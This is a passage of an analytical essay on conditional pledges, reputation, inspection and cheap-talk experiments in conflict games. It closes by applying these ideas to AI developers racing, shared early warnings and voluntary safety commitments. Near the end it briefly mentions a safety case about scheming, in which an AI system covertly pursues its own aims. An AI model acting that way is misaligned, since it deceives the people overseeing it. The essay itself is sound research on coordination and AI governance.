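For two players from the prisoner's dilemma, conditional pledges with an rk above 0.5 create a stag hunt, however large rk is. Neither player has to hold back against an aggressor, and if they end up racing, each gets −0.5, the same as without pledges. The drawback is that a conditional pledge does less to calm a nervous player, since the player pays nothing for pressing on if its fears turn out to be right. The table shows how sure the pledger must be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself:

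| Expected breach cost (rk) | Unconditional pledge | Conditional pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 17% | 58% |
| 4 | 0% | 50% |

A conditional pledge can therefore remove a player's temptation to exploit a rival, but not the fear of being exploited. Two players who make such pledges can still race each other and both truthfully claim to have kept their word.

Conditional pledges have the most effect when the pledger moves second and can see what its rival has done. Suppose both players again have prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Without a pledge, the second mover would press on even after seeing restraint, so the first mover presses on too. With a conditional pledge and an rk above 0.5, the second mover will hold back if the first mover does and press on otherwise. The first mover therefore holds back without having promised anything.

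If moves are simultaneous or hidden, a player can respond only to what it expects or suspects its rival is doing. An escape clause may then have to depend on the pledger's own judgement, for example by releasing it if it believes that a rival is pressing on. Outsiders cannot check that belief, so an aggressor can falsely claim to have had it. A clause that protects an honest pledger therefore also lowers r, the chance that anyone will establish a breach, for a dishonest one.

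Players could make firmer conditional promises if they could read each other's decision rules. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* studies such games, where conditional cooperation becomes possible, and shows that players cannot both fully observe each other's rules and be free to adopt any logically possible rule. For example, if one player's rule is to match the other's action and the other's rule is to do the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both rules.

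Schelling describes a less formal kind of escape clause. A negotiator who has to give way needs an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of the original commitment that the opponent also finds persuasive. Without one, the retreat reveals that the commitment was a fraud, and nobody will believe the next one. Vague wording helps in the same way as poor observation, because an audience cannot tell whether someone has made a "proportionate contribution" if the phrase has several meanings. This also explains why Schelling thinks a commitment usually has to rest on a principle or a round number. A union can plausibly refuse less than $2.00 an hour, but would struggle to explain why it could never accept a few cents less than some odd figure.

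### Where breach costs come from

Reputation is the most obvious source of a breach cost. Suppose two players from the prisoner's dilemma meet repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Both hold back until one detects a breach, and then both press on in every later round. Breaking the pledge gains a player 0.5 immediately. If the rival detects the breach, the player who broke the pledge loses 0.5 in each later round. There are four later rounds on average, so k is 2, and the pledge holds if the chance of detection is at least one quarter. If the chance of another round is 50%, k is only 0.5, and the pledge holds only if detection is certain.

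For this to work, the rival has to see the breach or infer it from its own losses. Inferring it is hard if the losses come late or could have other causes. The future also has to matter. If pressing on alone could settle the rivalry for good, the winner would face no later rounds in which the rival could punish it.

But the pledge may not cause the restraint. The players in this example could follow the same rule without promising anything, because each punishes the other for pressing on, not for lying. A pledge adds something if it makes clear which acts count as a breach, or if breaking it would make others trust the player less in its other dealings. Schelling gives the example of a union that negotiates with many employers and must hold firm with each, because the others would hear if it gave way. An employer that deals with only that union has no such reputation to put at risk.

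Audiences at home can impose costs too, though they don't always punish aggression. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström summarise a model they developed with Lucca, in which leaders want to stay in power and citizens support a leader only if they think his action was the best reply to the rival's. They assume that the median citizen prefers compromise but would fight back if attacked. The effect depends on whose support the leader needs:

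- **In a full democracy**, the leader needs the median citizen and survives only by matching the rival's action. Citizens punish him for attacking a peaceful rival, and also for being too soft on an aggressive one.
- **In a limited democracy**, the leader needs fewer supporters, and his own hawks are enough to save him if he attacks a peaceful rival. He loses power only if he holds back while the rival presses on.
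- **In a dictatorship**, the leader keeps power whatever he does, so his citizens' opinions don't affect his choice.

If staying in power is worth 1 to a leader with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, full democracy turns his temptation of 0.5 into a loss of 0.5. He will hold back, but only if he is at least 90% sure that his rival will too. Limited democracy leaves his temptation unchanged and increases his fear, and Baliga and Sjöström report that replacing any other regime with a limited democracy makes conflict more likely. The citizens in this model judge leaders by their actions rather than their promises, so they need to observe what both sides do, and a leader who secretly broke a pledge would lose nothing.

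A pledge that nobody can check can still restrain a player who hates breaking promises, because breaking it would bother him even if nobody found out. A dislike of lying is not quite enough. Someone who sincerely promises restraint and later changes his mind has not lied, so only a dislike of breaking the promise itself will hold him to it.

Scruples can restrain a player even if outsiders don't observe the player's conduct, but outsiders do need some idea of how common such scruples are. Suppose that some players in the prisoner's dilemma would lose 1 by breaking a promise, while the rest would lose nothing. All of them promise to hold back because they want their rivals to do the same. The scrupulous players will keep their promises only if they make up at least five sixths of all players. If they would lose 3 by breaking a promise, they will keep it even if they make up only one sixth,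 although most of their rivals will exploit them.

Experiments can measure how strong these scruples are in individuals. But in a government or a company, the person who made a promise may leave before it comes due, and their successor may feel no shame about breaking it.

### When failed reassurance becomes public

Publicity makes reputations possible, but it can also preserve the memory of failures. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov study both effects in a model with successive generations of players. Well-meaning players face a stag hunt, while hostile players never show restraint. Each player's only memory is a single, sometimes mistaken impression of the other side.

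Private reassurance from the older player loses credibility if it requires too little sacrifice, because hostile players copy it freely. If it requires too much, nobody sends it.

A suitable message cost can reduce conflict, as an example with the stag hunt payoffs used throughout (d = 4, μ = 1, c = 2) shows. Suppose an older player has an alarming memory, thinks there is a 10% chance that the other side is hostile, and expects staying silent to lead to a race, with a payoff of −2. A message costs 1. If well-meaning listeners respond to it by holding back five sixths of the time, the sender can expect restraint in 75% of cases. Sending the message and holding back then gives the older player −1 − 4 × 0.25 = −2, the same as staying silent, so it is willing to send the message some of the time. If it does so in 60% of such cases, the rate of conflict between two well-meaning players when the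 older one is alarmed falls from 100% to 50%.

These figures were calculated for this table and do not come from the paper. They hold only if enough hostile players also send the message to make listeners believe that only two thirds of senders will hold back. Otherwise listeners would always hold back after a message, and more players would want to send one.

Private messages don't shorten a conflict in this model, because the conflict ends only when a young player mistakes aggression for restraint and acts on that mistake in the next meeting. If such mistakes happen 10% of the time, a conflict lasts ten periods on average.

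Gyarmathy and Lukyanov then let some messages leak, along with what happened next. Two equilibria can exist whenever leaks are possible. In one, the first public success convinces everyone to hold back from then on. In the other, a public failure convinces everyone that reassurance is worthless, and well-meaning players fight forever. If the public record can be forgotten, these periods eventually end, but they can still be very long. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that public pledges are better if the public will rally round an early success, and that private channels are safer if it won't.

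To prove that publicity can lengthen conflicts even when neither trap is certain, they use a case where sending a message carries little or no penalty and senders press on anyway. A listener who understood this would never hold back after a message, but the proof requires that listeners sometimes do. The claim is plausible, but this argument doesn't establish it.

### What inspectors change

Inspection raises r, the chance that a breach is discovered. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma would lose 4 if others discovered that it had broken its pledge. If outsiders notice one breach in ten, the expected loss is 0.4, which is too little to restrain the player. The expected loss rises to 2 if inspectors catch half of all breaches, and two players who have both pledged can then hold back together.

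That calculation includes discovery only as a punishment for the pledger, but discovery also gives the rival information it may act on. In the inspection model in *The Hobbesian Trap*, a small country invests in a weapons programme that may fail. A major power sees the size of the investment, but not whether the programme succeeded, and then decides whether to attack.

Whether the small country wants to prove that it is armed or unarmed depends on the major power's motive. A fearful power attacks to get rid of dangerous weapons, so an unarmed country will invite inspectors. A greedy power wants the country's resources and is more likely to attack if the country is defenceless, so an armed country will display its weapons. If the small country knows the power's motive, compulsory inspection reveals nothing new, because the power can draw the right conclusion from the country's silence.

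Secrecy helps the small country when it doesn't know whether its opponent is motivated by greed or fear. Suppose a greedy power will attack if it thinks the chance that the country is armed is below 30%, and a fearful one will attack if it thinks the chance is above 60%. The country can invest just enough to have a 30% chance of acquiring weapons and then refuse to reveal the result. The greedy power then thinks an attack is too risky, and the fearful power is not frightened enough to attack. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt" and suggest that it may explain why Saddam Hussein did not reveal the truth either in the early 1990s, when he had weapons of mass destruction, or in the late 1990s, when he didn't.

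Compulsory inspection would remove the protection that secrecy gives. A fearful power would attack a country found to be armed, and a greedy power would attack one found to be unarmed. If both motives are equally likely, an attack follows half of the time, whatever the inspectors find. Secrecy doesn't always prevent war either. If the fearful power attacks when the probability that the country is armed is above 30%, and the greedy power attacks when it is below 60%, no probability deters both.

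Inspection can also encourage a country to acquire the weapons it is meant to expose. If the small country thinks there is an 80% chance that the major power is greedy, then under compulsory inspection it faces an 80% chance of attack if it is unarmed and a 20% chance if it is armed. It may therefore invest more in weapons than it would if it could keep the result secret.

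## What happens when people play these games in experiments

Laboratory experiments can provide the comparison that history lacks. Experimenters set the payoffs, let some pairs of players talk while keeping others silent, and count how many players hold back in each condition. If the pairs are otherwise alike, talk caused any difference in restraint. Vincent Crawford, whose work with Sobel founded the theory, reviewed such experiments in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (1998). In many of them, and in many since, people hold back more often after talking, even in some games where rational players would ignore what was said.

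### Prisoner's dilemmas, where talk should do nothing

In a prisoner's dilemma, rational players defect regardless of what they have said to each other, but real players often don't. David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) pooled experiments from 1958 to 1992 on the prisoner's dilemma and its many-player versions. He found that discussion raised the rate of cooperation by about 40 percentage points. Daniel Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) put the average effect at about one standard deviation, which is large by the standards of psychology. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face talk but only 0.46 for written messages, and a public pledge is more like a written message than a conversation.

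These results don't refute the theory, since players who dislike exploiting a partner may be playing a stag hunt, as Farrell and Rabin suggested. But the results show that monetary payoffs can be a poor guide to what people will do after talking to each other.

Most experiments use small sums, but the British television show *Golden Balls* ended with two contestants playing for much more. Each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each got half. If only one stole, that contestant got everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. A contestant never got less by stealing than by splitting, and got twice as much if the other contestant split. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler report in *Split or Steal?* (2012) that the stakes averaged more than $20,000 and that 53% of contestants split. Contestants were more willing to split when the jackpot was small by the show's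 standards, even if it would have seemed large elsewhere.

Every pair on the show talked before choosing, so the 53% can't be credited to talk without a silent group for comparison. The show does offer evidence about which promises to believe. In *Malleable Lies* (2019), Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder classified contestants' statements by whether they were explicit and whether they were conditional. Contestants who made conditional or merely implicit statements were less likely to split. They propose that people who mean to steal but dislike lying choose words they can later defend as true. "I'll split if you do" gives such a person a way out that "I will split" doesn't. This is a correlation, so making contestants speak plainly wouldn't necessarily make them split.

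### Stag hunts, where both sides need reassurance

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross, 1992) reports the standard experiment on talk in a stag hunt. Players chose between a safe action, worth 800 points whatever their partner did, and a risky one, worth 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. A player should take the risk only if at least 80% sure that the partner will too. Nearly all pairs ended up playing safe without talk, but nearly all reached the better outcome when both players could announce their intentions.

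Talk helped less when only one player could announce. *Coordination with Communication under Oath* reports that 65% of outcomes in that case were efficient over 11 rounds. The speaker may still choose the safe action if they doubt that the listener believed them.

This game is more favorable to promises than a conflict game because c is 200, d is 1,000 and μ is zero, so a player who means to play safe gains nothing by misleading the partner. Aumann's objection therefore doesn't apply to this game, but Charness also tested promises in a game where the objection does apply. Khan (2017) describes the procedure in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*. Players in groups of six changed partners and roles over ten rounds, and passed each other anonymous slips of paper saying "I intend to play A" or "I intend to play B". Charness also varied the payoffs to see how much the riskiness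 of cooperation mattered.

The messages worked well when players sent them before choosing an action, but were much less effective when players chose first. The payoffs were the same in both orders, and in both the partner saw only the message. This result fits Farrell's concession that Aumann is right about a speaker with a settled plan. It also means that a listener needs to know when the speaker decided, and outsiders seldom know this.

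The other direct test, by Clark, Kay and Sefton, is less encouraging. It used a similar design with simultaneous messages, ten rounds and changing partners. According to Khan's summary, agreements were fragile when players had a strict preference about what their partner did, as players in a conflict game always do. In a second game, where players had a positive reason to be truthful, informative messages still didn't always lead to the best outcome.

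### Words compared with deeds

In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2002) compared a partner's promises and past actions as guides to what the partner would do in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and chicken. Some players received a message from their partner before choosing, while others saw what their partner had done in the previous round.

Messages helped more than observing a partner's past behaviour when the payoffs gave players a reason to keep their word, and less when the payoffs didn't. In all three games, individual players took account of whichever kind of information they received. So people don't simply ignore promises that are worthless in theory, but such promises help them less than seeing how their partner has behaved.

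### An arms race in the laboratory

Khan's own experiment is a direct test of Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, in which a few committed aggressors frighten everyone else into pressing on. She recruited 160 people at the University of Birmingham and paired them for a single round. In the game, d was 11 and μ was 5. Each player privately learned its own cost of pressing on, and all of them knew how common each cost was:

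- 10% had a cost of 3, which made them committed aggressors.
- 40% had a cost of 5.1, so they preferred compromise, but only just.
- 50% had a higher cost, which was 9 in half of the sessions and 8 in the rest.

Each point was worth 50p, and Khan added 14 points to every payoff so that nobody could lose money. Half of the pairs had three minutes to chat by computer before choosing and could write almost anything except threats, insults or clues to their identity. Each condition had 40 players:

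| Cost for the peaceful half | Pressed on without talk | Pressed on after chatting |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 22 (55%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| 8 | 26 (65%) | 3 (7.5%) |

The results in the first column do not match the theory's prediction. Khan set the cost at 8 so that everyone would press on in the only equilibrium without talk, but 35% of players held back. The difference between 55% and 65% could easily be chance. Khan suggests that players did not work through the long chain of reasoning about what others would think.

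Her payoffs may be a simpler reason. A player with a cost of 8 who expects both tougher groups to press on faces a 50% chance of aggression, at which the two actions pay the same on average. If the 20 people in the room had exactly the announced mix of costs, ten of the other 19 belonged to the tougher groups, and pressing on paid about 8p more on average. The peaceful half therefore had almost no incentive to press on, so the experiment is a weak test of whether fear spreads.

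Talk had a much clearer effect, cutting aggression by at least 47 percentage points in both versions. This reduction cannot have come from the three-group equilibrium, in which the players in the middle announce that they are hawks. Khan did not analyse the messages, but that equilibrium would have left 54% of players pressing on. It also would not have been stable with her payoffs, because a middle player would have gained about 23p on average by sounding peaceful and then pressing on.

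Honest disclosure doesn't explain the result either. If all players had truthfully revealed their costs and then acted in their own interest, the committed aggressors and anyone who met one would have pressed on. That is 19% of players, still well above the 7.5% who did. Each condition should have had four committed aggressors, but only three players pressed on, so at least one aggressor must have held back. Given how the others behaved, an aggressor who held back earned about £1.20 less on average than by pressing on, and a middle player about 18p less.

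Nearly everyone probably promised to hold back and then kept the promise. This suggests that promises can produce restraint, but it doesn't support the theory, because the promises appear to have worked through a mechanism that isn't in the model.

Khan also tested the provocateur from Baliga and Sjöström's later model, who starts a conflict with one public statement. Another 160 people played two versions of the game, with and without a third party's recommendation. In some sessions, fewer players chose restraint after a recommendation, but no difference was statistically significant. The players may have ignored the recommendation. They may also have still preferred mutual restraint because it gave both sides the same payoff.

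### When half of all rivals are aggressors

In the arms race model, talk helps only if committed aggressors are very rare. Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli (2021), in *Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap*, tested talk when half of all players were aggressors. At the University of Düsseldorf, 200 people played 15 rounds, with a new partner and a newly drawn type each time. The payoffs fit the definition of a conflict game, with c = 30, μ = 4 and d = 40 for compromisers and c = 2, μ = 4 and d = 12 for aggressors.

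Players could either send one fixed sentence promising to hold back, or send nothing. In one version promising was free, and in another the sender lost 3 points. A third group couldn't communicate. Compromisers averaged 21.7 points per round without talk, 26.8 when promises took 3 points and 30.8 when they were free. In theory, free promises should not have raised their average above 30, the amount they earn if they all trust each other and every aggressor exploits them.

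Compromisers paid close attention to the promises, as their rates of holding back show:

| Who promised | Promises free | Promises cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | 97% | 99% |
| Only the other player | 76% | 87% |
| Only the compromiser | 45% | 74% |
| Neither | 32% | 46% |

Players were right to listen to the free promise, because 82% of compromisers made it and only 43% of aggressors did. Aggressors passed up more than half of their opportunities to lie, even though they had every financial reason to make the promise. The published rates imply that hearing a promise raised compromisers' rate of restraint from about 43% to 93%, which an aggressor could then exploit.

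Aggressors held back about 15% of the time whether or not players could talk. Those who promised to hold back were more likely to do so than those who stayed silent, but since the overall rate didn't change, the promises seem to have identified the aggressors who would have held back anyway. The extra restraint in this experiment came from the compromisers, who held back 55% of the time without talk and roughly 74% with free promises, because the promises helped them tell which partners they could trust.

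Kirchsteiger and colleagues explain the results with a model in which half of all players never break a promise. Aggressors of this kind stay silent because a promise would force them to hold back. The model predicts that compromisers average 31.25 points in equilibrium, close to the observed 30.8. The 50% share came from the same data, so the fit is less impressive than it looks, but the model does explain why aggressors would turn down a free chance to deceive.

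Charging a fee for promises made them more reliable. It reduced promises by aggressors from 43% to 4%, as the theory of costly signals would suggest. But it also reduced promises by compromisers from 82% to 49%, and overall the fee did more harm than good. When many people already dislike making false promises, a fee can deter promises from the people whose reassurance is needed.

Most messages were also honest in a related game, the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but disagree about which outcome is better. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025), each player had private information about their own preferences, and about 80% of messages revealed it truthfully. Players did better when only one of them could speak than when both could. This is the opposite of the stag hunt result, and it supports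 Farrell and Rabin's point about players who both want to lead.

### Threats and broken truces

Threats are also costless talk, but a threat that works restrains the listener instead of the speaker. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, studied a game in which a defender faced eight challengers in turn. Each challenger decided whether to challenge, and the defender then decided whether to fight. One third of defenders preferred to fight, and the rest preferred to give way. Later challengers could see how the defender had responded to earlier ones.

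Players first completed the sequence five times without communicating. Defenders could then send each challenger a private message saying whether they would fight. Later challengers didn't see the message, so bluffing couldn't damage a defender's reputation for honesty. Every defender had a reason to threaten, and in theory the threats should have had no effect.

In the first round, 83% of challengers entered when there was no talk, but only 38% did so after a threat. The effect was weaker in the second round and disappeared by the third, when challengers could judge defenders on their record. Threats had some effect even after a defender had backed down, reducing entry from 95% to 85%. Threatening to fight also made a given defender 16 percentage points more likely to do so in the first round, although with only 16 defenders this result is just short of the usual standard of significance.

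Everyone in this experiment played without talk first, so experience may explain some of the drop in entry. In equilibrium, challengers should stay out in the early rounds because even weak defenders will fight to build a reputation. Players who were learning this would have entered less often in the second half even if no one had made threats.

Tingley and Walter's review of earlier work also contains less encouraging results. In one bargaining experiment, talk made little difference. In another, liars gained at first but their partners later punished them. When players exaggerated their intention to enter a market, the others ignored them. The successes they list, including a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Majeski and Fricks, were in games where both sides could gain from cooperating.

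Agreements can hold even when one side comes to regret them. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (2015), Kimbrough, Rubin, Sheremeta and Shields offered players a way to settle a dispute without fighting, but the loser could ignore the result and fight anyway. Many losers accepted the result. Groups that paid to take part kept to the outcome more often, but conflict was more common overall when there was a fee. Similarly, when promises cost 3 points, the fee made them a better signal but people used them less.

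Players can also find restraint, or fail to, without any talk. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, had 228 students at Monash University play in pairs for 13 rounds. Players could buy "rockets" for a dollar each, and the one with more rockets could spend A$1.50 to wipe out the other's past earnings and nearly all of its future ones. An attacker gained no money, so players who cared only about money and knew the same of their partners would have bought no rockets and never attacked. The results were very different:

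| Condition | Pairs in which someone attacked |
|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 45% |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 10% |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, rockets visible | 70% |
| The same unequal start, with a chance to trade | 27% |

Abbink and colleagues attribute most of this violence to fear. Players couldn't send messages, so the experiment doesn't show what promises would have done, but it shows how much restraint can vary for other reasons. Hiding the rockets reduced attacks by about 35 percentage points, although players spent about as much on rockets as before. An attacker who couldn't see the other side's weakness could no longer be sure that a strike would succeed, and risked destroying itself as well. In pairs with an unequal start, the chance to trade cut attacks by 43 points. If players had also made promises, those promises could easily have been credited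 with the drop in attacks.

### Why people keep promises that nobody enforces

One explanation is that many people dislike lying. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), cited by Kirchsteiger and colleagues, reviewed 72 experiments in which people received private information and were paid more for reporting a higher number. They concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. *Coordination with Communication under Oath* used this dislike of lying by inviting players to sign an oath to tell the truth before they entered the laboratory. The oath didn't change the payoffs, but players communicated and coordinated more.

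In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Charness and Dufwenberg proposed guilt as another motive for keeping promises. A promise leads the listener to expect good treatment, and the speaker would feel guilty about disappointing that expectation. On this account, people keep a promise because they think the listener believes it, so they wouldn't have this reason to keep a promise that everyone treats as empty talk.

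In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), Christoph Vanberg tested whether people keep promises to avoid the guilt of disappointing others or because they want to keep their word. After players had exchanged messages, he switched some of them to new partners without telling those partners. The switched players could see what someone else had promised the new partner, so they knew what the partner expected. If people keep promises only to avoid disappointing others, it should not matter who made the promise. But players honoured their own promises much more than someone else's, even though their partners' expectations were about the same. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word, beyond any wish to meet expectations.

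Talk also helps players coordinate, even those without scruples. Only a few players need to be honest for this to begin, because their honesty gives selfish players a reason to trust. This seems to explain most of the Düsseldorf result, where some players' promises changed how others behaved. Coordination can't explain why Khan's committed aggressors held back, since they gained nothing from it.

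Tingley and Walter also suggest that a message may show that the speaker understands the game. A defender who threatens probably knows that fighting early is to their advantage, while one who does not may be confused. They think state leaders differ in skill about as much as the students in their experiment did, but they offer no evidence for this. If experienced negotiators all know what to say, their messages reveal little about how well each of them understands the situation.

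### From players in a laboratory to organisations

Participants in these experiments had little to gain by lying. At the Düsseldorf exchange rate of 25 points to the euro, a false promise was worth about five cents per round to an aggressor, and more than half the time aggressors gave up the five cents rather than lie. That is weak evidence of what a company would do if breaking a promise were worth a billion dollars. *Golden Balls* offers some evidence that people keep their scruples when the prize is worth a year's salary, but it can't show how much of the splitting was due to talk. Its contestants were also on television, so friends, relatives and strangers would see whether they had lied.

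A second difference is that each player in Khan's experiment learned the partner's type and choice at the end. The partner was an anonymous stranger who couldn't punish anyone, but players who wanted to appear honest to that partner still had a reason to keep their word. They would lose that reason if a breach could never come to light. The experiments are therefore good evidence about unenforceable promises, but weaker evidence about ones that nobody can check.

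Most participants in these experiments were students, but it probably matters more that each of them acted alone. A 2003 review of psychological research by Wildschut and colleagues found that groups tend to behave more competitively than individuals in these games. Members can encourage each other to put the group first, and each can feel less responsible for the result. Vanberg's result also casts doubt on pledges that pass to a successor, because his players felt much less bound by a promise that somebody else had made.

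The consequences of breaking a pledge might make organisations more reliable than Khan's players, who never met again, but that extra reliability would not come from talk alone. The part of the laboratory effect that comes from private conscience is the least likely to carry over to organisations.

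## Models and experiments on AI developers in a race

How an AI developer responds to a rival's pledge depends on which conflict game the two are playing, and researchers disagree about which one it is. For AI developers, μ in the payoff table is the value of a lead, d is the loss from falling behind, and c, the cost of pressing on, is mainly the developer's own expected loss from the accident risk that its speed adds. A catastrophe might also harm millions of other people, but c includes that harm only if the developer cares about them or would have to compensate them.

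### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt used so far (d = 4, μ = 1) differ only in c, which is 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second. Suppose a developer would lose 20 in a catastrophe. If racing adds 2.5 percentage points to the risk, c is 0.5 and the developer races whatever its rival does. If racing adds 10 points, c is 2 and the developer holds back if it trusts its rival to do the same. Two people who agree on what winning is worth can therefore disagree about which game developers are playing if they disagree about how dangerous racing is.

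*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that the prize may be smaller than racers think and that racing increases several risks, which amounts to a lower μ and a higher c. It also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

Others see the race as a stag hunt, also called a "trust dilemma". Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) list them in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* among those who call the race a trust dilemma.

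Some company leaders have described preferences like those of a player in a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These statements are costless talk, and a company that planned to keep racing while the others paused would have the same reason to make them.

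Chicken has less support as a description of the whole race. It requires a developer to prefer falling behind to joining the race, so c must be above d. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends only on how far the leading developer has progressed. A developer catching up with a racing rival adds no risk, so it has little reason to back down. Chicken would fit better if each developer's system were a separate source of danger and falling behind did little harm.

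The same companies may also be playing several games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses game theory to study AI safety risks, models capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and brinkmanship as chicken. If this mapping is right, a promise to adopt a common testing standard is more likely to change behaviour than a promise to slow down.

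Two formal models show how the game changes as the danger grows. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose between pausing and racing, and racing is assumed to carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would do little damage compared with the value of winning safely, both race, especially if they are nearly level. If it would do more damage, both may prefer a mutual pause but fear that the other will cheat. If it would do still more, both pause without any help. In another case, the leader pauses and the state behind it races to overtake.

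Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find something similar for two companies. Each can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. In one example, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research advances at half of the companies' top speed. The result depends on the effective disaster rate while they race:

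| Disaster rate | Equilibria | Closest conflict game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting restraint | None, because both companies earn more by racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and keeping pace with safety research | Stag hunt |
| Above 1 | Keeping pace with safety research, but not constant racing | Restraint always best |

At a disaster rate of 0.9, two companies that start level and keep pace with safety research each get about 0.40, compared with 0.34 if they race. But a company that slows down while its rival keeps racing does slightly worse than if it had raced too. The companies send no messages in this model, but in the middle range a promise could help them settle on the better equilibrium. Below 0.5, mutual restraint would earn both companies less than racing, so they have no reason to agree to it unless they also care about the harm a disaster would do to others.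 The models help clarify the dispute, but they don't settle it because nobody has measured the real disaster rate.

### Why a rival's warning can look like a trick

If the game depends on the danger, a laboratory that discovered a serious risk could change the game by telling its rival, and both might then prefer to stop. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, examines why this may fail. In the model, two competing laboratories each have a private early warning system. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its warning evidence to the other.

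Each laboratory gains if the other slows down, whether or not the danger is real, and this can make an honest warning useless. In the payoff table, suppose there is a 20% chance that racing is dangerous, in which case c is 2 for both laboratories, and that c is otherwise 0.5. Laboratory A knows whether racing is dangerous, but laboratory B does not. If the danger is real and B believes A's warning, both can hold back and get 0 instead of −2. But if there is no danger, A can send the same warning, wait for B to hold back and then race alone, which gives A 0.5 instead of −0.5. B therefore ignores the warning, and both laboratories race even when it is true.

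Now suppose B can examine the evidence. It never rejects a true warning, but it catches only some of the false ones. A will still send false warnings, because getting caught only leads to the race that would have happened anyway. If B holds back after a warning, it gains 1 if the warning is true and loses 3.5 if it is false, so it needs to be at least seven ninths sure that the warning is true. With these numbers, B has to catch about 93% of false warnings before it can trust the warnings that pass its check. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* similarly concludes that a warning is most credible if the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself.

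A penalty for false warnings would let B deter them while catching fewer. If A lost more than 1 whenever B exposed a false warning, B would need to catch only half of them, because A would no longer gain by sending them. This example is simpler than the published model, in which both laboratories receive private warnings.

The model's first main result is a "hysteresis trap". Laboratories keep their risk thresholds too high because they fear losing their position in the race, so even compelling warnings do not lead them to coordinate. Hysteresis means that an outcome depends on where a system started as well as on present conditions. The payoff table also has this property. A laboratory holds back once c is above 1 if it is sure its rival will hold back, but only once c is above 4 if it is sure its rival will race.

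Suppose the evidence gradually raises c from 0.5 to 3. Two laboratories that are already racing will continue, because neither expects the other to stop. If both had been holding back when c reached 3, neither would have wanted to start a race. Evidence strong enough to keep laboratories from starting a race may therefore be too weak to stop one already under way.

In the second result, a laboratory that sincerely wants its rival to act may be tempted to share only its most alarming findings. A rival that suspects this selective disclosure will discount everything it receives, including evidence that the laboratory reported fairly. Sally's exact claims about her ability failed for the same reason. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* also assesses whether laboratories could manipulate current early warning systems, and proposes a simple way to score warnings. The scoring method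 draws on a published safety case (a structured safety argument) about scheming, where an AI system covertly pursues its own aims.

The mechanism is plausible, but a model cannot show how often real laboratories dismiss warnings for this reason. The implication for pledges is discouraging, because a rival may be able to repeat the tests behind a shared warning but cannot yet test a promise about next year's conduct.

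*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a limited disaster would do little by itself to slow a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and might even speed it up. Trust would not be the obstacle, because nobody could suspect a rival of inventing an accident that everyone could see. Such a disaster would help slow the race if it led to new liability rules or to windfall clauses, which oblige a winner to share extreme profits. Those measures would change c or μ directly. The prediction depends heavily on the size of the prize, and a developer that found second place acceptable might react differently.

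### Pledges with penalties, and pledges without them

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a more hopeful model of safety pledges. In each round of a race, two developers choose between safe and unsafe work. Safe work costs more, and in the main example unsafe work is one and a half times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a developer that took risks may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

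With that speed advantage, individual and collective interests conflict only when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, the developers are better off taking the risk, and above it they tend to work safely anyway. A penalty for all unsafe work would therefore discourage useful risks at the low end. Han and colleagues let developers choose whether to sign an agreement instead:

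1. Both have to sign for the agreement to take effect.
2. If a developer signs and then works unsafely, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. In the examples, its speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, which is below the safe speed of 1.
3. If a developer refuses to sign, nobody punishes it, but partners who would have worked safely under an agreement work unsafely too.

The simulated population includes developers who sign commitments and then break them, and developers tend to copy whichever strategies are doing well. Han and colleagues report that the commitments benefit society at every level of risk and improve safety more than punishment alone at middle levels of risk.

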